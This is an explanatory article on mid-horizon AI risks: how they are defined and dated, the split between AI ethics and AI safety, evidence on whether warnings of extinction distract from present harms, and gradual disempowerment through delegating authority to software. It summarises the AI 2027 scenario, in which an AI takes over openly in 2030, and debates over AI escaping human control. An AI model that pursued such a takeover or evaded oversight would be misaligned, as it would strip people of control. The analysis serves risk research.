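# Mid-horizon AI risks: are they neglected between present harms and existential catastrophe?

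## What counts as a near-term, mid-horizon or long-term AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will seriously harm people or societies because people misuse them, they malfunction, or people come to depend on them in harmful ways. Researchers usually sort these risks by time. "Near-term" risks are already here or close at hand, such as biased software and fraud. "Long-term" risks would come from systems far more capable than today's and, at the extreme, include human extinction. The risks in between have no settled name. Authors call them "medium-term", "mid-term" or "intermediate", and they do not all mean the same thing by these terms.

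Mid-horizon AI risks have had a reputation for neglect since at least 2019, when Parson, Re and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, described "a wide gap receiving less attention" between studies of immediate problems and studies of existential ones. Whether they were right, and whether the gap persists, depends a good deal on which risks count as mid-horizon. A risk can look neglected simply because someone has defined it in a way that excludes most of the relevant work.

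### Sorting by technology and sorting by consequences

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Seth Baum, 2020) lists six scales on which people place AI when they call it near-term or long-term. The medium term falls between the two ends of each scale.

| Scale | Near-term end | Long-term end |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology | the soonest years | the most distant years |
| Feasibility | what developers can already build | what would be hardest to build |
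| Certainty | systems that clearly can exist | speculative systems |
| Capability | the least capable AI | the most capable AI |
| Impact | the mildest effects on society | the most extreme effects |
| Urgency | the most urgent | the least urgent |

Baum considers the near-term entries for impact and urgency debatable. The impact ranking is based on the assumption that later AI will affect later society more than today's AI affects today's society. Someone who thinks that only present people count morally would rank near-term AI highest. Counting all the effects of today's systems on later periods would also raise near-term AI's score.

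Few people in the debate base their arguments on dates. Presentists, Baum's name for those who favour attention to near-term AI, tend to stress what engineers can build and what anyone can know about it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists, who favour attention to long-term AI, stress how capable a system could become and how much it could change. Baum wanted to know whether a middle period could matter to both camps or would be a "dead zone" of interest to neither, and so defined the near term by the presentists' criteria and the long term by the futurists'. Baum's near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment without a research breakthrough, while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Baum considered defining long-term AI by large, transformative effects, but those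 words are vague, and AI arguably already had such effects in 2020.

Defining near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability lets the two overlap in time, which Baum calls "chronological blurring". The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to fly through the 2050s. If the air force fitted it with current targeting software and never replaced it, that software would still be near-term AI in 2055. Human-level AI might arrive well before then, but it would be long-term AI on the day it appeared. The labels also depend on when they are applied. A system that needed a breakthrough in 2020 and is on sale in 2026 has moved from Baum's medium term to the near term.

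Parson and colleagues had defined the middle range differently, as AI that operates at a greater scale than any present decision-maker but that people still largely develop and deploy. Such AI might take over functions in ways that strip current officials or managers of power, or steer outcomes that nobody now decides, such as those of a market. The continuing human role separates the middle range from scenarios of runaway machines. Baum finds this definition reasonable for studying governance, but quibbles that near-term AI arguably works at large scale already and that long-term AI need not escape human control.

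Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the two familiar labels bundle together four separate choices about what to study:

- Capabilities: current AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones.
- Extremity: effects of every size, or mainly the very large ones.

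Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time, while the last two have more to do with why a researcher chooses one problem over another. The distinction between capabilities and impacts matters most here, because existing technology can have long-term effects, and anyone who assumes that only future technology can have them will overlook these. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that rely on large amounts of data will eventually affect privacy norms.

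Some risks involve fairly ordinary technology but delayed harm. They include the gradual handing of authority to AI systems and the weakening of institutions, the durable bodies and rules through which people make and check collective decisions. Much of the technology involved would count as near-term AI under Baum's definitions, so these risks form a distinct group only when sorted by when the harm arrives.

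### A window of two to eight years

From here on, a mid-horizon risk means a risk of serious, hard-to-reverse harm that would begin about two to eight years from now, roughly 2028 to 2034. Near-term harm means damage from AI systems that exist now or are about to enter use. The two could overlap, since a system in use today may do its worst damage in 2031. If that later damage would be serious and hard to reverse, it counts as mid-horizon.

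The window of two to eight years is a convention, and other authors choose differently. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of medium-term impacts is what different sectors might look like in five to ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) follows testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and puts the medium term at one to three years, so that anything later is long-term. *R²AI* (2025) gives no years but says that risks become "more systemic and difficult to contain" in the medium term. A harm that set in during 2030 would therefore be medium-term for some of these authors and long-term for others. If mid-horizon risks turned out to be neglected between two and eight years but not between one and ten, the finding would be a result of the chosen window.

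A risk's severity is separate from its timing, and neither "existential" nor "catastrophic" implies a distant date. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That covers extinction, and also a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that leave recovery possible. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who adopt Baum's three terms, argue that AI well short of human level can already act as a risk factor, making an existential catastrophe from another source more likely or harder to respond to. It might, for instance, fuel an arms race.

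Expert estimates also combine near dates with severe harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and asked them to rate 24 risks over a single period, late 2025 to late 2030. If governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm at about 13% for false information and 18% (confidence interval 12% to 25%) for power centralization, in which those who own or control AI concentrate power and resources. A familiar present-day harm and a structural one therefore have overlapping estimates for the same five years. These percentages call for caution because they are averages of personal judgement, and losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. Forecasting tournaments with far stricter thresholds, 800 million deaths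 in one case, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

### Four dates for one risk

"That risk is five years away" is ambiguous. It could mean that in five years someone might build the necessary system, people might begin to suffer from its use, or the situation might become very hard to reverse (lock-in). It could also mean that five years remain to start addressing the risk. These dates can be years apart, and not always in the expected order.

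The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people planning careers in AI safety should be concerned with the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much, rather than the day AI systems take political control. He gives examples in which the first day comes before the second. In one, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In another, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments cannot take the problem seriously, even though AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

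Action has to start earlier still, because remedies take time:

latest useful start = date of lock-in − time the remedy needs

If lock-in comes in 2029 and a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, drafting has to begin in 2026. Contrary to the usual ranking, preventing a harm that nobody will feel until 2031 can therefore be more urgent than addressing a present harm that could still be fixed in 2031.

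Starting as early as possible means acting on poor information. Parson and colleagues describe a tension familiar from older technologies. At first nobody knows what the effects will be, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology has gained supporters with an interest in its expansion. Parson and colleagues do not present this as a universal rule, but it suggests that the time for action is a period of years that begins with poor information and ends with strong resistance.

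Lock-in may also take years. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might be lost gradually, and that the loss may already have begun. This is probably typical of slow risks. A "point of no return" is then an approximation, and dating it requires judging how much lost influence is too much.

### Three test cases

The first example is a hiring tool accused of bias. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, has sued Workday over the AI screening features in the software it sells to employers for handling job applications. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that a federal court in San Francisco allowed a nationwide claim that the software discriminated against applicants aged 40 or over. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday denies making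 any of the decisions at issue and says there is no evidence its AI scored these applicants. In November 2026, it asked the judge to break up the group.

These are still allegations. If they are true, the harm is near-term, because the capability and the harm both arrived some time ago, the time to act is now, and lock-in is weak. An employer can switch a feature off and a court can award damages, though neither gives a person back the years spent out of work. If a decade of such screening pushed many older people out of the labour market for good, that would be a separate harm with a later date. It could be mid-horizon even though the software was the same, because the label applies to the harm rather than the product.

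Parson and colleagues list AI that partly replaces state decision-making among their intermediate risks, and wrote in 2019 that small examples were already common. Suppose, for example, that a welfare ministry buys software in 2026 to assess disability claims. Experienced caseworkers review its recommendations and overturn a few. The software does well, so the ministry does not replace caseworkers who retire. In 2029 the last people who could assess a claim from scratch, and teach others to do it, leave. In 2031 a change in the law makes the software wrong about a whole class of claimants, and none of the ministry's remaining staff can tell.

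Here the capability arrives in 2026, lock-in in 2029 and the harm in 2031. The useful time to act is 2027 or 2028, when the ministry still has people who can train their successors, though there is not yet a scandal to justify the expense. The years are arbitrary, but the harm would still come last, because losing the ability to catch errors does no harm until there is an error to catch. The ministry could perhaps hire experts again if other ministries had kept theirs. If they had all made the same saving, there would be nobody to hire, and rebuilding the skill would take years. On those terms the case is mid-horizon, though the software would count as near-term AI under Baum's definitions.

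An AI takeover in 2030 is harder to classify. The best-known version is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the story, a company begins in November 2027 to use internally a system far better than the best human researchers. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The economy then booms, and the AI takes over openly only in 2030. The outcome is therefore locked in more than two years before the visible harm, and the committee vote that might have prevented it takes place even earlier.

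This is a long-term, existential risk by type, since it needs AI at or above human level, but it is mid-horizon by date. The date is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that 2027 was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Stretching the whole scenario to match that pace is crude, but it would move the takeover to about 2031 or 2032, still inside the mid-horizon window.

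Whether mid-horizon risks look neglected could depend on how we classify AI takeover. If it counts as mid-horizon, so does all the work on preventing it, and the category will hardly look neglected. If it doesn't, what remains is mostly the slower risks of delegated decisions and weakened institutions. The claim of neglect is about those slower risks, so it is better to classify takeover as long-term because of the type of risk it is, and to note separately when it might happen.

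### What "neglected" can mean

A problem can be neglected because few resources are devoted to it in absolute terms. If five people in the world studied how ministries lose the ability to check their software, the subject would be neglected in this sense, however important it was. Baum made this kind of claim about medium-term AI in 2020, having found only two publications, both by Parson and colleagues, that explicitly singled it out for attention.

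A risk can also be neglected in the sense that it receives few resources relative to its expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If two risks each receive $20 million a year, but one has an expected cost of $10 billion and the other $100 million, the first is neglected compared with the second. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises putting in effort in proportion to expected harm. Baum had this sense in mind too when calling the medium term "neglected relative to its inherent importance".

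In the third sense, a problem is neglected if an extra $1 million would do more good there than elsewhere, perhaps because nobody has yet paid for the obvious first studies. Parson and colleagues used something like this reasoning when they chose the middle range. Others were already doing excellent work on immediate and existential concerns, and they wanted to avoid repeating it.

A risk can be neglected in one of these senses but not in another. Spending on a trivial problem may be tiny and still be enough. A grave problem may receive a far smaller share of spending than its share of expected harm, yet more money may do little good because nobody knows how to use it. How much good it would do depends on tractability, meaning how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. Grant records can show that spending on a risk is low, but judging that it is too low also requires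 an estimate of the harm or of what more money would achieve.

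## How did concern about AI divide into two camps, and does one draw attention from the other?

The division between the two camps predates ChatGPT. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces the futurists, who focus on long-term AI, to the field's early days, when some researchers expected machines to think like people soon. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would leave human intelligence far behind. When no such machines appeared, most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job, and some came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability. Baum dates presentism, the focus on near-term AI, to this shift.

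Two developments sharpened the disagreement in the mid-2010s. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, made present-day products matter more and bold forecasts easier to believe. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also led people to take seriously the idea that AI could end humanity. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that such warnings were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", including racism and sexism in algorithms that categorise people. Two public statements made the charge of distraction famous seven years later.

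### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories feared losing control of civilisation, but they also asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take over everyone's jobs. They wanted well-resourced institutions to cope with the disruption AI would bring, "especially to democracy".

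Critics focused mostly on the letter's warning about losing control. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement needed immediately. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, whose authors did not welcome the citation. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, says in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

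The second statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May. It called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike the first statement, it didn't mention jobs or propaganda. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected some of the reactions. Mark Riedl argued that research money and attention are limited, so a focus on extinction implies that other harms don't matter. Joanna Bryson suspected that the statement was an attempt to derail the European Union's AI Act.

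Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped to draft the statement, replied in *TIME* with *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most signatories were academics who didn't work in industry. They mainly argued that present and future harms share causes: developers can't reliably make systems do what they intend, and competition rewards them for releasing systems too early. For instance, one American health system used past spending as a proxy for patients' needs and so gave too little care to Black patients, on whom less money had historically been spent. Brauner and Chan proposed remedies for both kinds of harm, including independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions.

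Shared causes make shared remedies possible, but two problems with a common cause can still compete for the same grant, so Riedl's point about scarcity remains unanswered. Brauner and Chan concede that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

### The case for each camp

People now tend to call the presentists' field "AI ethics" and the futurists' field "AI safety". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) find both names misleading. Concern for future generations is an ethical position, and biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it harms. The names are still useful as shorthand.

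The presentist case starts with people who have already been hurt. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, list wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Investigators can document such harms and say who is responsible. Hanna and Bender consider the evidence for catastrophe much weaker, partly because it often comes from companies that won't let outsiders examine their data. They also think the warnings serve a political purpose, letting executives make weak voluntary promises about imaginary dangers while their products do damage. Their claim that language models had no ability to reason has aged badly, but that doesn't make harms such as wrongful arrests any less serious.

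Baum presents the futurist case as an argument from equality. If all lives count equally, then so do future lives, and there could be far more of those than there are people alive today. Even a small chance that AI would end humanity could then outweigh almost any present problem. Baum notes the irony that the same principle that makes racial bias in sentencing wrong also leads some futurists to treat that bias as a minor issue.

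But people can worry about extinction without accepting that philosophy. Brauner and Chan cite Hinton's estimate that AI could broadly surpass human thinking within five to 20 years. If that is right and such systems might kill everyone, most of the people at risk are already alive.

According to Bristow and colleagues, the camps disagree most deeply about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Much of the remaining division follows from this disagreement, including how each side judges the other's good faith, because people who are sure a danger is imaginary will look for some other reason why intelligent people keep talking about it.

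### Three proposals for peace

Baum proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Both presentists and futurists can be societalists, which gives them a common cause in persuading computer scientists to care about consequences at all. The proposal doesn't settle which consequences to put first, and Baum was content to leave that to ordinary political argument.

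*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure and leave aside their reasons for wanting it. This suits disputes in which the underlying disagreement looks intractable and some shared problem is urgent. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. In AI, one person could support audits to catch discrimination and another could support the same audits to catch dangerous capabilities.

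Stix and Maas also warned that policymakers who watch experts quarrel may start to treat them as rival interest groups. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 may have reduced researchers' political influence, with the scientists whose united opposition to missile defences helped to bring about a treaty in 1972. Their historical cases, three in all, can't establish that unity made the difference. Still, agreements of this sort have appeared. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly called for three American policies aimed at both current and future harms.

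Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. It can then tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company, for example, plans for next month's spill and for the end of its business model at the same meeting. Extinction might be rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination very high in likelihood and lower in impact. Critics of the extinction statement could then say exactly where they think its signatories went wrong.

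Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they see choosing which risks to discuss as itself an exercise of power. They therefore separate the evaluation of a risk from its politics, meaning the effects of talking about it. A warning can be true and still draw attention away from something else, so evidence about the danger can't settle whether warnings about it distract people.

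### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms?

"Distraction" could mean that readers stop worrying about biased software, that researchers change topics, that regulators write different laws, or that foundations fund different projects. Each claim needs its own evidence. Timing is weak evidence for any of them, because trends that occur together may share a cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have caused the surges in both AI investment and fear.

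Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate ones. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that they would differ only in content. They then asked participants, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

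Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though only the first increase remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

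One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (P = 0.051). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, and its reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. Because the third study's sample was larger, the earlier drop was probably noise, though British readers may react differently or changes in the questions may have mattered. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes these numbers better than their paper's title does.

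A more basic limit of the experiment is that people can report more worry about every risk at once on a rating scale, but money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence that concern about one set of risks doesn't distract individuals from the other, but leaves open whether it draws away funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

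If anything, campaigners who warn of extinction struggle to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

### How separate are the researchers?

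Displacement is more plausible among researchers than among newspaper readers, because time a researcher spends on one topic can't be spent on the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

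The social separation looks large. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields would collapse without a few brokers.

Their own controls make this result less striking. When they shuffled the labels at random without changing the network, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the paths, because a few prolific authors connect much of the network whatever their subject. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut that group's share to zero, but it also did so when the labels were shuffled.

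Another measure compares how many pairs of authors can reach each other within five co-authorship steps:

| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with random labels | 21.5% |

The gap between 16.9% and 21.5% is real. But ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers, which would be surprising if the two camps were closed. More than half of the authors in this network, 2,328 of 4,564, counted as mixed.

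The study leaves out journals and preprints, and a good deal of safety research never goes through a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included preprints in a collection of 3,555 papers and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But a paper also gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so much of the 95.4% may be ordinary specialisation. Only 32 papers were attempts to discredit the other side, so the hostility of 2023 hardly shows up in the research literature.

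Neither study shows one field taking anything from the other. Rare co-authorship between two fields doesn't mean that one distracts from the other; geologists and ornithologists also seldom write papers together. Evidence of displacement would have to show that people, places or money moved from ethics to safety, or would have gone to ethics if safety had not attracted them.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

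The more careful presentists no longer dismiss the future. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, says it takes short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. In the nonprofit's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to treating human-level AI as inevitable and as the only risk that matters. If a calculation multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by nearly infinite future generations, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh the result. Loi and colleagues argue that near-term and long-term work could inform each other in principle, but not while one framework is built to override the other.

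This objection is strong against one version of the futurist case. It is much weaker against someone who expects dangerous AI within 20 years and cares only about people now living, because that person's argument doesn't depend on future generations. Loi and colleagues also say that the long-term view attracts outsized resources, a claim that can be tested against grant records.

Critics repeated the older accusation in the autumn of 2026, as AI companies issued more dire warnings. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that existential claims are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", with companies lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing law. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that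 many risks are real but thought constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse.

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Alexander also shows that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when Amodei had no job in technology. It would be odd for Amodei to have invented the danger to sell a product he wouldn't have for years.

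Alexander makes a good case that the warnings are sincere. But he treats distraction as one of the corporate plots he is refuting, and sincere warnings could still distract legislators by taking up their time. Bristow and colleagues had already observed a similar side effect: talk of existential risk can help companies attract investors and staff whether or not the concern is valid. Gebru criticizes the motives behind the warnings and Alexander defends them, but neither examines how legislators spent their time, which is the evidence needed to tell whether the warnings distracted them.

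### Problems that fit neither camp

Both camps have named problems that fall between present harms and existential catastrophe. Hanna and Bender want research on the harm that comes from delegating authority to automated systems. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for institutions that could withstand political disruption, and in March 2026 it published a declaration against replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Sætra and Danaher place the gradual loss of control over water and electricity systems between discrimination and runaway AI. Stix and Maas thought it particularly important to handle mid-term effects, since systems well below human level might already pose catastrophic risks.

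Naming a problem doesn't mean that anyone works on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that issues where ethics and safety meet can "fall through the cracks" when each field keeps to its own agenda. They describe this as a danger of the two fields coexisting politely, and they don't measure how often it happens. Bristow and colleagues also think that some topics on neither agenda get too little public debate, but their example is fair global access to advanced AI rather than the decay of institutions.

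Sorting papers by camp won't show how large the gap is. Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists put "loss of control" under safety and "meaningful human control" under ethics, so a study of officials who defer to software could be counted in either camp depending on its author's vocabulary. The boundary also depends on how "safety" is defined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the narrow meaning that dominates AI developers' own frameworks, which covers misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and it puts unaccountable decisions under ethics. The *International AI Safety Report*, a broader survey of the field, includes systemic risks.

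The division could still matter because each field may miss problems it doesn't know how to check for. In the case of the welfare ministry that bought software to assess disability claims, an ethics researcher might find that the software made equally few mistakes for every group of claimants, and a safety researcher might find no sign of deception. Even if both were right, the ministry could still be about to lose the last caseworker able to assess a claim without the software.

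## How could authority pass to AI systems through many small decisions?

In the example of the welfare ministry, the ministry bought software to advise officials on disability claims, and the officials went on signing every decision. Nobody proposed that the software should decide claims. But after 2029 the signatures meant little, because nobody still at the ministry could have assessed a claim independently.

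Those officials kept nominal authority, which belongs to whoever formally signs off a decision, but effective authority belongs to whoever or whatever determines the outcome. As a rough test, if an official would have signed even if the software had recommended the opposite, effective authority has passed to the software. This kind of delegation needs no law or announcement, and it is often harmless, as when a shopkeeper sensibly relies on the till's arithmetic without checking it.

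### How review becomes a formality

Suppose an office receives 10,000 AI recommendations a year and spends six minutes reviewing each. That takes 1,000 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. The recommendations are usually right, so the reviewers usually accept them. Because the software is cheap to run, the office finds more uses for it, and the volume rises tenfold while the staff stays the same size. The same 1,000 hours now have to cover 100,000 recommendations, which leaves 36 seconds for each, and the office has given up control without anyone deciding to.

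Suppose the software is wrong 2% of the time, a six-minute review catches 80% of its mistakes, and a 36-second review catches 10%. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Time per review | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Mistakes by the software | 200 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes caught | 160 | 200 |
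| Mistakes that get through | 40 | 1,800 |
| Share of recommendations overturned | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Although 45 times as many mistakes get through as before, the reviewers overturn more recommendations than they used to, so they have no reason to feel idle. The share they overturn falls by seven-eighths, and a manager who tracks it might well conclude that the software has improved and that review is a waste of money.

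The software might really have improved. If its error rate had fallen to 0.4%, each applicant would face a slightly lower risk of a wrong decision than at the start, even with almost no review. The office would have given up effective authority but gotten better decisions. With 36-second reviews, though, it can't tell whether the software has improved.

More staff would help, but the office doesn't strictly need them. It could spend its 1,000 hours checking a random tenth of the recommendations, at six minutes each. The software would effectively decide the other 90,000 cases, but the office would have a decent estimate of the error rate, so it would retain authority over whether to keep using the software. A few people would also stay in practice at checking cases. An institution can therefore keep control as volume rises, but only if someone reorganises the checking, and a falling share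 of overturned decisions gives nobody a reason to do that.

Someone who spends 36 seconds on a file doesn't learn to assess one from scratch. This loss of skill may even begin before the software is good enough to replace anyone, because firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite positioning. Losing the ability to check is different, because people need it to find out whether the replacement works.

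Competition can then make the change hard to undo. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders. The firm gets richer and doesn't feel that it has lost anything, so its competitors copy it. Later, a board can still vote to change direction against its AI's advice, but the share price may then collapse because the AI had the better strategy.

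This competitive pressure is much weaker in some places than in others. A welfare ministry, for example, doesn't lose claimants to a faster ministry. Kulveit and colleagues list these incentives for governments to adopt AI: rivalry with other states, lower administrative costs and a workforce that doesn't take bribes or challenge its superiors. Budget pressure alone could probably lead to the 36-second review, but a minister could still reverse it.

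### From one office to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to the economy, the state and culture. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which humans lose influence through many small steps, without a sudden takeover, even if no AI system disobeys anyone or seeks power. They think it could end in an existential catastrophe. The idea resembles Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative existential risk, in which smaller harms interact and weaken society's resilience.

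Their argument starts from the premise that economies and governments mostly serve people, although nothing guarantees this. People in rich countries can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living and customers have earned the money to pay them. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people drive most of both supply and demand. The premise is hard to dispute, as long as "mostly" allows for exceptions such as wars and pollution.

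The next premise is that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. People also influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need may matter more. It is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." The main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income rather than taxes. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and depend less on everyone else.

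That claim is too strong, since slave owners needed the labour of the people they enslaved, whose lives could still be terrible. People gain protection from being able to withhold something, which depends on law and organisation as well as usefulness. Retired people produce little, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. These cases suggest that deliberate controls can survive without much economic dependence, but neither is a clean test, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes.

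Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence would weaken if AI took over most work. Strikes would lose their force, and consumers without wages would have less to spend. The state could fund itself with taxes on AI profits, and automated police wouldn't refuse an order. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, disputes the economic part. It points out that people can lose their wages and still have income. If AI systems own nothing, all the profit from their work goes to the people who own them. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and share out the proceeds.

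Duvenaud answers that ownership has protected elites poorly when a new source of wealth appeared. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Duvenaud concedes to Wiblin, though, that people might keep collecting some small income from a machine economy forever, and calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story. The aristocrats also lost out to other people, so their decline is a better precedent for power moving between groups of humans than for humans losing it altogether.

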